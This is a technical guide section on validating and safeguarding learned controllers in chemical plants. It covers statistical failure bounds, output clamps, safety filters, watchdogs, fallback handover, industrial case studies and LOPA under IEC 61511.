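Engineers may want to know how bad a run can get as well as whether it fails. In the scenario approach, they simulate *N* random runs, discard the *r* − 1 worst and take the worst remaining value, such as a peak temperature, as the limit. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, prove a version for *M* controllers tested on the same runs. With confidence 1 − δ, a new run exceeds each controller's limit with probability at most ε if

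Σ C(*N*, *i*) · ε^*i* · (1 − ε)^(*N* − *i*) ≤ δ/*M*, summed over *i* from 0 to *r* − 1

Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs from *N*. With one controller and no discarded runs, this reduces to the zero-failure formula.

Karg and colleagues tested networks that steer a kite towing a boat, which must stay at least 100 metres high. The networks imitated a predictive controller that added a safety margin of 0, 2, 4 or 6 metres to that limit. Each network flew 1,388 simulated runs of 60 seconds and passed if no more than three failed. The networks completed 660, 1,380, 1,385 and 1,387 runs successfully, respectively, so only those with the two larger margins passed. Their chance of failure is at most 2 percent per minute of flight, which would be far too high for a reactor. The 4-metre margin reduced average pull by only about 1.5 percent. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization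 for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) uses similar margins for process control and computes them during training.

The best recent example of sampling on a process unit uses a simulated stirred-tank reactor. In *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026) trained a network to imitate a predictive controller and its state estimator. The network reads the concentration and sets the jacket temperature every half hour. The reactor stayed within its temperature and concentration limits in all 150,000 random runs, so the chance of a violation in a new run is at most 1 in 10,000, with 99.9999 percent confidence. The runs varied only the starting conditions and the measurement noise, so this bound does not cover hot feed or fouling that reduces the jacket's heat transfer.

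The formula assumes that engineers fixed the controllers before drawing the runs. If they retrain a network on the failures, they need new runs to evaluate it, because counting the old ones as evidence would be misleading. An extension covers designs tuned on the sampled runs, but it requires a convex problem, and training a network is not one. The extension also needs more runs as the number of tuned values grows, and three values take about 6,300 runs for a limit of 1 in 1,000. Scenario methods can also support a proof. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) combines them with branch and bound to assess the stability of a learned predictive controller.

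Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, avoid sampling error by bounding the network's error using how densely the training data cover the plant states and how quickly the outputs can change between those states. They illustrate the method on a reactor with four state variables, but dense coverage requires many more training points as variables are added.

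### Conformal bounds

A conformal bound also ranks past results, but makes a weaker promise from fewer runs. Engineers simulate *n* runs, sort their peak temperatures from lowest to highest and take the value in position

*k* = ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next run exceeds this value with probability at most α, provided that all the runs, including the next one, are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. For α = 1 in 1,000, this takes only 999 runs, compared with 2,995 for the scenario bound.

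The conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of 999 runs the engineers might have drawn. For the one set they have, there is about a 37 percent chance that the true probability of exceeding the limit is above 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who reads the conformal figure as a 95 percent confidence limit will be too optimistic.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole policies. Its program searches for the conditions where a policy begins to fail, predicts the policy's risk and adds a safety margin based on 500 other policies. It then deploys the policy, rejects it or leaves a conventional controller in charge. The tests used a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Of the policies the program deployed, 4.4 percent were unsafe, compared with 9.2 percent for a similar program based on adaptive stress testing.

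The guarantee is looser than that result. It allows up to 10 percent of all policies to be both unsafe and deployed. If fewer than a tenth of the policies were unsafe, deploying every one would satisfy it. If the program deployed only a fifth of them, half of the deployed policies could be unsafe. Exchangeability also fails when a plant submits the best-looking of many policies. When the test conditions differed from the assumed ones by 30 percent, the unsafe share rose to 19.4 percent, or 9.2 percent with repeated recalibration.

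### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Engineers draw the disturbances *x* from a distribution *q* that favours failures, instead of the plant's own distribution *p*, and estimate the failure chance as

(1/*N*) · Σ *I*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *I* is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if *q* gives some chance to every failure that can occur under *p*.

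Suppose only the feed temperature varies, with a standard deviation of 1.75 K. In the linear model, the network loses control of the reactor when the feed is about 7 K too hot. That is four standard deviations, so only about 3 runs in 100,000 fail, and ordinary sampling would need a very large number of runs. If the engineers centre the distribution on 7 K instead, half the runs fail, and a thousand runs estimate the failure chance with a standard error of about 7 percent of its value.

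Suppose the network also fails when the feed is more than 5.25 K too cold, because it saw few cold states in training. This happens in about 1.35 runs per 1,000, over 40 times as often as the hot failure. The shifted simulation would almost never draw such cold feed, so its estimate would still be 3 in 100,000, with the same small standard error. Engineers should therefore search for different kinds of failure first and include all of them in *q*, along with some ordinary runs.

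### How much operating experience counts

The same calculation works for operating hours. If dangerous faults occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *t* hours is exp(−λ*t*). Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/*t*. After four years (35,040 hours) without a dangerous fault, the limit is still about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Lowering it to 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit that the safety standard IEC 61511 applies to ordinary control systems, would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous fault.

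Ten plants could collect those hours in under three and a half years, but only if they ran the same network under similar conditions. They would have to restart the count each time they retrained the network.

Most operating hours are also uneventful. A plant with two serious upsets a year has only eight in four years, and a controller that handles all eight could still have up to a 31 percent chance of failing in the next one. Simulation can help by testing the upsets directly. With two upsets a year, a rate of 10⁻⁵ faults per hour allows the controller to fail in about 4 percent of them, and 67 successful random runs are enough to show that it meets this limit. The result then depends on the list of upsets, their frequency and the simulator being accurate.

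### Choose the disturbances

The bounds depend on the distribution from which engineers draw the runs. For the same reactor and network, about 1.8 runs in 1,000 fail in the linear model with the normal distributions from the stress-testing example, compared with about 0.2 in 1,000 with the even distributions from the falsification example. A plant with few recorded upsets may have no data that favour one set of distributions over the other.

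It is better to separate ordinary variation from upsets. Plant records usually hold enough data for the ordinary variation in feed, weather and instruments. For upsets, engineers can take the causes from the HAZOP worksheet, estimate how often each occurs from maintenance records or similar plants, and let its size range up to the physical limit. They then estimate the failure chance for each group separately and add the results, weighted by frequency:

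*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

The weights *w* are usually the least certain part of the total, so the report should also give each *p*. For example, Jang and colleagues mix 70 percent normal conditions with 30 percent stress. A plant with a different mix could reweight the results only if they were reported separately.

The effect of a disturbance depends on how long it lasts as well as its size. A 1 K variation in feed temperature typically moves *z* by 0.74 K if it holds for a whole run, but by only 0.19 K if the simulation draws a new value every 5 seconds, because the changes mostly cancel. A simulation with independent noise at every step can therefore make a controller look much safer than it is. Tests should also include lasting changes that the controller cannot measure. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, an ordinary learned policy tracked its set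 point poorly both before and after an unmeasured step in feed concentration.

Engineers can check how much the choice of distribution matters by repeating the test with different ones. Karg and colleagues ran their 4-metre controller under four distributions, and between one and three of the 1,388 runs failed under each. This is reassuring for moderate errors in the assumed distribution, but all four covered broadly similar conditions.

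### Measure what the runs covered

Engineers can use the formulas for measuring deviations to sort the runs by guide word, plant state and duration, because the number of runs alone does not show which deviations were tested. The example network has nine applicable guide words, so five bands of *z* and four durations give 180 cells. For each cell, the team records the number of random runs, the number of failures and the lowest robustness.

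Most random runs will fall in a few cells near normal operation. To bound the failure chance in one cell at 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, engineers need 299 random runs there, all successful, or 53,820 across all 180 cells. For 95 percent confidence that all 180 bounds hold together, they need 815 per cell, or 146,700 in total. That many runs is feasible for this small model but not for a simulator that takes an hour per run, so the team should start with cells near the tolerance curve.

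A cell may stay empty because the network never produces that deviation, or because nobody has found the disturbance that triggers it. Engineers can force the deviation by overriding the network's output, which tests the plant and its fallback but not the network. If a directed search also fails to fill the cell, the team should record it as "not reached" rather than "safe".

Part-X, one of the methods in the competition that Khandait and colleagues describe, automates part of this work. It divides the range of disturbances into regions, samples each one and keeps dividing them to enclose the failures. It can also estimate the probability of failing behaviour, but the estimate relies on a statistical model of the robustness between samples. The regions are ranges of disturbances, so the team still has to match them to guide words.

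### What simulator error does to the bound

These bounds apply only to the simulator. If the probability of any outcome differs between simulator and plant by at most *d*, then after *N* successful runs the plant's failure probability is at most about 3/*N* + *d*. If *d* is 1 percent, even a million runs cannot bring this bound below 1 percent. Engineers can seldom measure *d* for rare failures, because the plant has produced too few of them to compare.

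Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertain values in a known model from errors in the model's structure. Engineers can vary uncertain values between runs, but they cannot sample a mechanism that the model leaves out, such as the coolant delay in the example reactor.

Uncertainty in the plant's parameters can be enough to invalidate a good test result. With a clean jacket, the network in the falsification example failed only when three disturbances coincided. If fouling cuts the jacket's heat transfer by a tenth, the network loses control of the reactor even with no other disturbance. Testing only with a clean jacket would miss this failure, even over a million runs.

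Zhang and colleagues therefore search on two levels for the smallest change in the plant's parameters that can make the controller fail. The outer search changes the parameters, and the inner search looks for starting states or inputs that cause a failure. In the linear model of the example reactor, losing about 5 percent of the heat transfer is enough to cause one. Operators should clean the jacket or switch to another controller well before the loss reaches that level.

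## Limit the controller while the plant runs

A proof or a search has to cover every output the network might send to the plant. Engineers can reduce that work by adding limits outside the network that cut off some outputs, correct others, or take control away from the network when something looks wrong. The team then has fewer deviations to analyse, but it also has to analyse the limits, because each can cause a deviation of its own.

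Guidance from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency distinguishes an "external safety mechanism", which monitors and corrects an AI system's output, from independent safety systems, which work without the AI system. The safeguards in the table are external safety mechanisms, while the example reactor's trip is an independent safety system.

| Safeguard | Guide words it limits | Guide words it leaves | Guide words it can create |
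|---|---|---|---|
| Output clamp | More, less | Reverse, late and oscillating, within the clamp | Less, when an upset needs a bigger response |
| Rate limit | Too fast, rapid oscillating | No, slow oscillating | Late |
| Safety filter | More, less, reverse | Any that come from a false reading | Part of, oscillating |
| Watchdog | No, oscillating | More, less, reverse, other than | Too fast, from a needless switch |
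| Unfamiliar-input detector | All, in unfamiliar states | All, in familiar states | Too fast, from a needless switch |
| Fallback controller | The duration of any deviation | Any that come from a shared instrument | Too fast or late, during the switch |

### Clamps and rate limits

An output clamp replaces any request outside a fixed band with the nearest value inside it. The clamp has to be outside the network, usually in the plant's control system. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa explains that the company's learning algorithm receives a penalty as it moves away from set boundaries. Such a penalty makes the controller less likely to cross a boundary but, unlike a clamp, does not prevent it from doing so.

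In the example reactor, the network can set the coolant temperature anywhere from 290 to 310 K. If engineers clamp the network to a narrower band around 300 K but let the fallback use the full range, the tolerance formula gives the longest time the worst permitted output can last before the fallback must take over. The clamp also lowers the level above which the network itself can no longer bring down *z*, the combined measure of temperature and concentration.

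| Clamp, either side of 300 K | Time before recovery is lost | Largest *z* the network can correct alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 K | 15 seconds | 7.4 K |
| 5 K | 23 seconds | 3.7 K |
| 3 K | 31 seconds | 2.2 K |
| 1 K | 51 seconds | 0.7 K |

With a 3 K clamp, a monitor has six sampling intervals to detect a bad output instead of three. The full reactor equations shorten these times from 31 to about 23 seconds and from 15 to about 11 seconds. But with this clamp, if the reactor is more than 2.2 K too hot at normal concentration, even a perfect network can't bring it back without help.

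This matters in ordinary operation too. The network that cools by 2 K for each kelvin of *z* can handle feed almost 7 K too hot with its full range, but only about 2 K too hot with the 3 K clamp. If the feed temperature varies with a standard deviation of 1.75 K, as in the importance-sampling example, about one run in eight would overheat with the clamp unless the fallback took over, compared with about 3 in 100,000 without the clamp. The clamp makes a bad network less dangerous but makes a good one depend on the fallback, so it is sensible only if the fallback is very reliable.

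A clamp centred on a fixed value can also become wrong as the plant ages. If the network's output is limited to between 297 and 303 K, it cannot reach the 294 K that the reactor needs once its jacket is fouled.

One alternative is to centre the clamp on the fallback's output, so that the network only adds a correction of up to 3 K. The fallback then responds to a rising temperature whatever the network does. With a constant error of 3 K, the reactor settles about 1.8 K too hot. The remaining danger is oscillation. In the linear model, a 3 K correction that changes sign at the worst moments, about every 75 seconds, can build up temperature swings of about 5 K, at which point the fallback reaches its own limit.

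A rate limit restricts how far the output may move between samples. For this reactor, it looks better than the 3 K clamp. If the coolant starts at 300 K and can change by at most 1 K every 5 seconds, the worst output takes about 32 seconds to put the reactor beyond recovery. With this limit, the network can still correct a *z* of about 3.2 K on its own. The advantage shrinks if the coolant is already warm when the fault begins, and a rate limit tight enough to help can also delay a good response.

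The rate limit must apply only to the network. If it also applied to the fallback, the fallback would take 100 seconds to move the coolant from 310 to 290 K, and the reactor would trip long before then.

### Replace an unsafe output with the nearest safe one

A clamp applies the same band in every plant state, although 303 K is harmless when the reactor is cold and dangerous when it is hot. A safety filter uses the current state to decide which outputs are acceptable. At each sample, it solves a small optimisation problem:

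minimise ‖*u* − *u*net‖²

subject to *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) ∈ *S* for every permitted disturbance *w*, and *u* within the actuator limits

Here *u*net is the network's output, *u* is the output the plant receives, *x* is the current state and *f* predicts the next state. *S* is an invariant set, a region the plant can always stay inside with a suitable *u*. If *u*net would keep the plant in *S*, the filter passes it on unchanged.

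For the example reactor, *S* could be the states where *z* is within 4 K of zero, with up to 0.5 K of disturbance per interval. On the hot side, the condition is the one a proof would have to check for the network:

coolant temperature ≤ 300 + 17.8 − 6.4 · *z*

When *z* is 1 K, the filter allows any coolant temperature in the range. When *z* is 3 K, it allows at most 298.6 K, so it replaces a request for 303 K with 298.6 K. With a matching limit on the cold side, the reactor stays in *S* no matter how badly the network is trained. Engineers can therefore prove the filter safe once, and the proof still holds after they retrain the network. They still need to test the network, mainly to find out how well it runs the plant and how often the filter corrects it.

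The proof depends on the accuracy of the filter's model and instruments. If the temperature transmitter reads 1 K low, a true *z* of 3 K registers as 2 K, and the filter permits coolant at 305 K. After one interval, *z* is about 4.8 K and the reactor has left *S*. The network and the filter would usually read the same transmitter, so the filter gives little protection against this fault. Fouling also makes the filter ineffective, because losing a tenth of the heat transfer adds about 1 K to *z* in each interval, twice the allowance.

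Engineers also have to decide what happens when no output meets the condition. If a large disturbance pushes *z* to 6 K, even the coldest coolant can't return the reactor to *S* in one interval. Engineers usually apply full cooling and hand control to the fallback. The same rule can apply when a solver doesn't finish in time, although this example has only one output, so a simple formula gives the solution.

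With several outputs, "nearest" depends on the weight given to each, which someone has to choose because a kelvin of coolant and a litre per minute of feed are not comparable. Suppose the network outputs a command for more feed and more cooling, and the filter reduces the cooling increase because that change has the smaller weight. The model should prevent immediate harm, but the team needs to examine such partial corrections under the guide word "part of". A filter can also switch in and out at the edge of *S* and make the output oscillate.

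A record of every correction is useful even when the filter works perfectly. If corrections rise from one a week to ten a day, the plant or the network has probably changed.

### Watch for frozen outputs and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest watchdog checks that the network is still running. The network's computer increases a counter at every sample, and the control system switches to the fallback if the counter stops. This covers a crashed program or a broken link, which can happen because many learned controllers run on a separate computer. Yokogawa's agent, for example, is a small program that exchanges data with the plant's control system over OPC, a standard industrial connection, according to Chemical Processing.

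A program can keep counting while its output stays frozen, so the watchdog should also compare the output with plant measurements. For the example reactor, a suitable rule is to switch if the reactor temperature has moved by more than 0.5 K in 15 seconds while the requested coolant temperature has moved by less than 0.2 K. A working network would have moved the requested temperature by about 1 K. The reactor temperature condition prevents a switch when the output is constant only because the reactor is steady. With the reactor at 351 K and the coolant frozen at 300 K, the full equations allow a little under 30 seconds for recovery, so a 15-second test uses about half of that time.

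The watchdog can detect oscillation by adding up the movement of the output. A coolant temperature that jumps between 290 and 310 K at every sample moves 80 K in 20 seconds, and the reactor can withstand this pattern for about 44 seconds. A slow oscillation with a period of several minutes is harder to detect, because the watchdog needs a few swings to distinguish it from a response to changing feed.

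Neither watchdog would catch an output that is smooth, responsive and wrong. A detector can check every sample for one possible warning sign, inputs that differ from the network's training data. In steady operation with constant feed, the example reactor contains about 0.46 mol/L of A at 352 K. If the instruments show 0.52 mol/L at the same temperature, each reading may be within its normal range, but the combination is unusual. A detector that compares the concentration with the value expected from the temperature would flag it. In this state, a policy that follows concentration instead of temperature warms the coolant when it should cool it.

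For larger plants, engineers can train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. It reconstructs unfamiliar inputs less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an input is.

The threshold is a compromise. At one sample every 5 seconds, a detector that raises a false alarm once in 10,000 samples would raise nearly two a day. Waiting for a second unusual sample reduces false alarms but delays detection by another 5 seconds. Some faults don't make the inputs unusual. For example, a reactor with a fouled jacket may still be at 350 K and 0.5 mol/L, the most familiar state.

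### Hand over to the fallback

Control engineers normally try to make a transfer between controllers "bumpless", meaning that the output doesn't jump. For a fallback with an integral term, the control system keeps adjusting that term while the network is in charge:

integral term = current output − *K*p · *e*

When the fallback takes over, it starts from the network's last output and gradually moves away from it. The example reactor's fallback has no integral term, but engineers can get the same effect by taking the difference between the two outputs at the switch, adding it to the fallback's output, and slowly reducing it to zero.

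Starting the fallback at the network's last output is good practice for a planned switch but can be disastrous in an emergency, because the fallback begins by repeating the output that made the switch necessary. Suppose the network has set the coolant to 310 K and the reactor needs 290 K. If the 20 K difference fades with a time constant of 10 seconds, the largest *z* from which the reactor can recover falls from 7.4 K to about 2.7 K in the linear model. This reduces the time available to detect the fault from 15 seconds to between 6 and 7 seconds.

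The control system therefore needs two ways to transfer control from the network to the fallback. When an operator switches the network off during normal running, the output should change smoothly. When a watchdog, a filter or a detector switches it off, the fallback should apply its own output at once, and the plant has to tolerate the jump. If a sudden temperature change could crack a vessel lining, the team has to weigh that damage against the runaway that the immediate switch prevents.

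A network that regains control as soon as the alarm clears may fail again before the reactor has recovered. It is safer to leave the network off until an operator has checked the cause and the interlock on temperature and concentration permits the switch. Any memory the network has, such as a running total of past errors, should restart from values that match the current state.

### The ENEOS Materials column

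The best-documented plant with a learned controller is a distillation column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi site in Japan. The performance figures come from ENEOS Materials and the controller's supplier, Yokogawa. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, sponsored by Yokogawa, reports a talk by ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura.

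Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The companies chose the column because conventional controllers had not achieved this, and they did not replace any conventional loop that already worked well.

The controller was introduced in stages. It was first trained on a dynamic simulator built from plant data. Engineers then examined its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they found an output hard to explain or the energy saving unclear. For the next six months, the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

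*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) describes the project at this advisory stage, when JSR owned the plant. The developers had trained the controller on simulator data, tested it on a year of real plant data, and limited its output range to match the equipment's safe operating specifications.

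An advisory period gives good evidence about the recommendations that operators accept, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to the ones they rejected, which may matter most. A team should therefore record each rejected recommendation as a possible deviation, with the plant state and the operator's reason, and run it in the simulator.

The controller then ran the column directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to the companies, it ran for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Rule-based limits constrained its outputs, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to conventional control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say the controller works within 5 percent either side of the target level. During the trial, operators telephoned several times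 to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

Sakura says the controller has been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. The outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C over the first year. The companies also report that the controller uses about 40 percent less steam than manual control did. This figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not steam use across the plant (Yokogawa, 2023).

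This is a strong record for a control system, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures. If takeovers happened at a constant rate, 840 hours without one would still be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as one every 280 hours. The four years are much better evidence, though they may not all belong to one controller. According to the company's case history, a new, more stable version started in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but counting operating hours would require knowing which version ran when.

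The column also seems much more forgiving than the example reactor. Operators could control it by adjusting the valves every 15 minutes, so a poor setting presumably took minutes rather than seconds to cause trouble. Being able to stop the controller by hand is a useful safeguard on the column, but a manual stop would come too late on the reactor.

### A kernel method with a factorised action space

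The Yokkaichi controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), not a deep neural network. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed FKDPP from a kernel method for training robots. *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) introduced the algorithm.

A kernel method evaluates a plant state by its similarity to sample states, instead of passing the measurements through layers of trained units. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related algorithm that uses an approximate kernel to handle many measurements and a factorised action space to handle many valves. The algorithm performed comparably to an advanced model-based controller on a commercial plant simulator.

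Factorising the action space breaks the choice of a joint action into smaller parts. With five possible settings for each of 13 valves, there are about 1.2 billion combinations but only 65 individual settings. Factorising makes learning much easier, but the safety analysis still has to cover every combination because the plant can still receive all of them.

In its basic form, dynamic policy programming chooses from a finite list of actions. If a plant's controller works this way, the analysis is simpler in one respect because the team can list every output and delete the dangerous ones. The sizes of the "more" and "less" deviations are then known exactly. If each action is a small valve move, "too fast" is limited as well.

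Even with a finite list of actions, the plant state is still continuous, so the team still has to find out where the controller chooses each action. The number of possible action sequences also grows quickly with their length. If each of two valves can move up, move down or stay put, there are nine joint moves and about 3.5 billion sequences of ten moves. A short list can also cause oscillation. If the example reactor needed coolant at 296 K and the controller could choose only 290, 300 or 310 K, it would have to keep switching between 290 and 300 K.

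The Yokkaichi record is therefore good evidence for introducing a learned controller in stages and keeping the plant's safeguards active, but weaker evidence about how neural networks behave between their training points.

The same applies to Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where several FKDPP agents control acid gas removal together. The three phases there also differed from the stages at Yokkaichi, in that they extended control to more sections of the unit until the agents controlled the core process. Hydrocarbon Engineering gives the companies' initial results as 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less power, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The announcement mentions the existing plant's safety functions but not the agents' output limits or what the other agents do when one stops. For coordinated agents, the response to one stopping deserves its own row in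 the worksheet.

### Neural networks in closed loop

Some refineries use neural networks in closed loop. The software company Imubit sells "Closed Loop Neural Networks" (*AI Process Optimization*) and presents a case study on a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Its *Discover Your Plant’s True Process Relationship* describes another case study, on a customer's catalytic cracking unit.

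There is little public information about safeguards. Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production* says that operators can change the controller's constraints and move limits while it runs, within ranges set by engineers. These correspond roughly to clamps and rate limits. Adjustable limits are practical, but a safety analysis can rely only on the widest setting operators are allowed to choose. The company's pages are marketing material, and they don't explain what happens when an instrument fails or an input is unfamiliar.

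More is public about a system that ENEOS Corporation, the parent of ENEOS Materials, developed with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks for its Kawasaki refinery. The system first ran in a two-day trial on a butadiene extraction unit, where it moved 12 valves at once, according to ENEOS (2021). Continuous operation began in January 2023 with nine valves, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (2023). Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World’s First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that the companies extended the system a year later to a crude oil distillation unit, where it monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves.

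The system may well contain neural networks, since Preferred Networks specialises in deep learning, but the companies have not confirmed this. The Liaison Council describes the system only as supervised regression, which learns from past data to predict later product properties and flows.

The council's 2021 summary predates continuous operation but is unusually specific about safeguards. The controller's output goes to the plant without an operator's approval. That output must stay within a safe operating range, and the diagram shows logic that can overwrite it, with separate interlocks and alarms. The system must also report "this is an unknown field" when the plant is outside the range the controller learned from.

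The developers also set a target limit on how often the detector treats an unfamiliar state as familiar. This is the right error to measure, because the opposite mistake only interrupts production. The summary does not give the target rate or describe what the plant does after the message appears.

### Choose a controller that needs less analysis

Engineers can also reduce the analysis by choosing a different kind of controller. One approach is to keep the policy close to past operation. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, learn from records of earlier start-ups and product changes, without a plant model or new experiments. They train one network to predict the total future reward *Q* of an output *a* in state *s*. An autoencoder learns which combinations of state and output occur in the records. At each step, a solver then chooses the output that maximises

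*Q*(*s*, *a*) − λ₁ · ρ(*s*, *a*) − λ₂ · ‖*a* − *a*previous‖²

within fixed output limits. Here ρ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the last term discourages sudden moves. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each penalty counts.

The main attraction for a safety reviewer is that the three terms are separate. When the controller produces a strange output, an engineer can see whether it came from a high predicted reward or a weak penalty. In simulations of starting up a polymerisation reactor and changing grades on a paper machine, the controller's average reward was higher than that of the best recorded run.

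A high enough predicted reward can outweigh the penalties, however, so they do not strictly limit the controller. The prediction is least reliable where there are few records. Only the fixed output range is certain to hold, and the paper gives two such ranges for the reactor's coolant, 280 to 400 K and 300 to 355 K. The algorithm can also change the weights once the plant has stayed near its target for a while, so a reviewer has to test it with the weights used before and after the change.

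Staying close to past operation can even be the wrong choice. If the jacket of the example reactor had recently fouled, the correct coolant temperature at a reactor temperature of 350 K would be 294 K. The records would show coolant at about 300 K in that state, so the method's penalty would push the output back towards less cooling.

Another approach is to let the network choose a recipe and leave conventional loops to carry it out. Brandner and Lucia illustrate what a recipe looks like with a tank that an operator fills and empties:

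1. Start the feed pump at rate θ₁.
2. Wait until the level reaches θ₂.
3. Stop the pump and wait for time θ₃.
4. Open the outlet valve to θ₄ percent.
5. Wait until the level falls below θ₅.

The network chooses only these five values, which it can adapt to the state of the plant. Each value has a physical meaning, so a HAZOP team can apply the usual guide words to it. For example, "more θ₂" means filling the tank too high. If θ₂ is above the overflow, the level never reaches θ₂, so the second step never ends and the tank overflows. Clamping θ₂ below the overflow prevents this.

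In their simulations of an industrial polymerisation reactor, Brandner and Lucia found that learned recipes could approach the performance of an optimal controller. However, the network has less freedom because it can't add steps to the recipe. The team still has to study the conventional loops with every combination of settings the network may give them. For example, a PID gain that suits one phase of a batch may cause instability in the next.

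## Credit the safeguards and repeat the study after a change

Clamps, filters and fallbacks make dangerous outputs rarer or shorter, but engineers still have to estimate how often one will get past every safeguard and cause an accident. In process plants, they usually do this with layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which examines one cause-consequence pair from the HAZOP at a time.

### One scenario for the example reactor

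The team estimates how often the cause occurs and multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

*f* = *f*₀ · *P*₁ · *P*₂ · …

Here *f* is the number of accidents per year, *f*₀ is the number of times per year the cause occurs, and each *P* is the failure probability of one safeguard. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of the cause and of each other.

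For the example reactor, the cause is the network setting the coolant to 310 K when the reactor needs 300 K, and the consequence is a runaway that bursts the vessel. Suppose the company accepts at most one such accident in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 per year. An analyst might first assume that the network makes this error 0.1 times a year, that the operator fails to act correctly on the alarm one time in ten, and that the trip fails one time in 100. For operators, HSE considers a failure rate of one in ten typical in a well-designed system and one in 100 the best a plant can claim. The accident frequency is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, which just meets the target.

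The calculation should not credit the operator, because this reactor heats too fast for someone to respond to an alarm. An alarm set at 360 K would sound about 15 seconds after the error began, and the reactor would reach the trip setting 5 seconds later. Without credit for the operator, the estimated frequency is 0.001 accidents per year, ten times the target. To meet the target, the trip must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands.

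The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A function that fails once in 1,000 demands is at the most reliable end of SIL 2. The trip must also be fast enough. In this scenario, the reactor is heating by about 3 K per second when it reaches 370 K, so a trip that took 5 seconds to act would let it heat by more than 15 K.

### What IEC 61511 lets a plant assume

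The figure of 0.1 errors per year comes from a limit in the standard. A plant may not assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 0.088 failures, or about one every 11 years, which most companies round to one every ten years.

Ed Marszal, who has worked on the US committee for the standard since 1994, explains the limit in the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast. For a controller that acts continuously, SIL 1 begins at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. A plant that claims a lower failure rate is claiming to have a safety controller, and must design, test and maintain it as one.

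This limit lets a plant use a neural network without first proving that it is highly reliable. The other safeguards must already cope with a controller that fails about once a decade. Even with good evidence that the network fails only once a century, the plant could not install a weaker trip unless it treated the network as a safety controller.

The limit is only the lowest failure rate a plant may claim, and a particular controller may fail more often. HSE expects plants to support the claimed rate with operating experience from a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data. Marszal considers 0.1 per year pessimistic for the hardware of a conventional loop, which leaves room for human errors such as an operator leaving the loop in manual. Learned controllers have no comparable record, and a single plant would need decades to build one. HSE advises plants to treat direct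 control by a learning system as novel and to assess the risks accordingly.

### When the network asks too much of the trip

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error every month instead of once in ten years. A trip that is tested once a year and fails on average once in 1,000 demands develops a dangerous fault about 0.002 times a year. With monthly errors, the next demand will usually come before the next test, so nearly every such fault leads to an accident. The accident rate is then almost 0.002 per year, nearly 20 times the target. As a rule of thumb, HSE recommends testing ten times as often as demands occur, which here means a test every three days.

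The network may also make the trip necessary in a state that the trip's designers never considered. If the reactor has fallen to its cold steady state, at 324 K, and the network then sets the coolant to 310 K, the reactor reaches 370 K in about 70 seconds. By then it still contains about 0.62 mol/L of unreacted A, compared with 0.41 when the same error begins at 350 K, and it is heating about twice as fast. A trip sized for the usual cooling failure might be too slow. HSE asks operators of plants with heat-producing reactions to show that their protection can handle the worst mixtures and conditions, and a network can create conditions that nobody included in that assessment.

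One faulty network can raise the feed and reduce the cooling at the same time, so the LOPA also needs a scenario for that combination that uses the network's full failure rate.

The limit is still useful despite these concerns, but the trip's specification has to match the network. IEC requires that specification to include the assumed causes and frequency of demands. If searches and random runs suggest a rate higher than 0.1 per year, the team should use the higher rate.

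### When safeguards share parts

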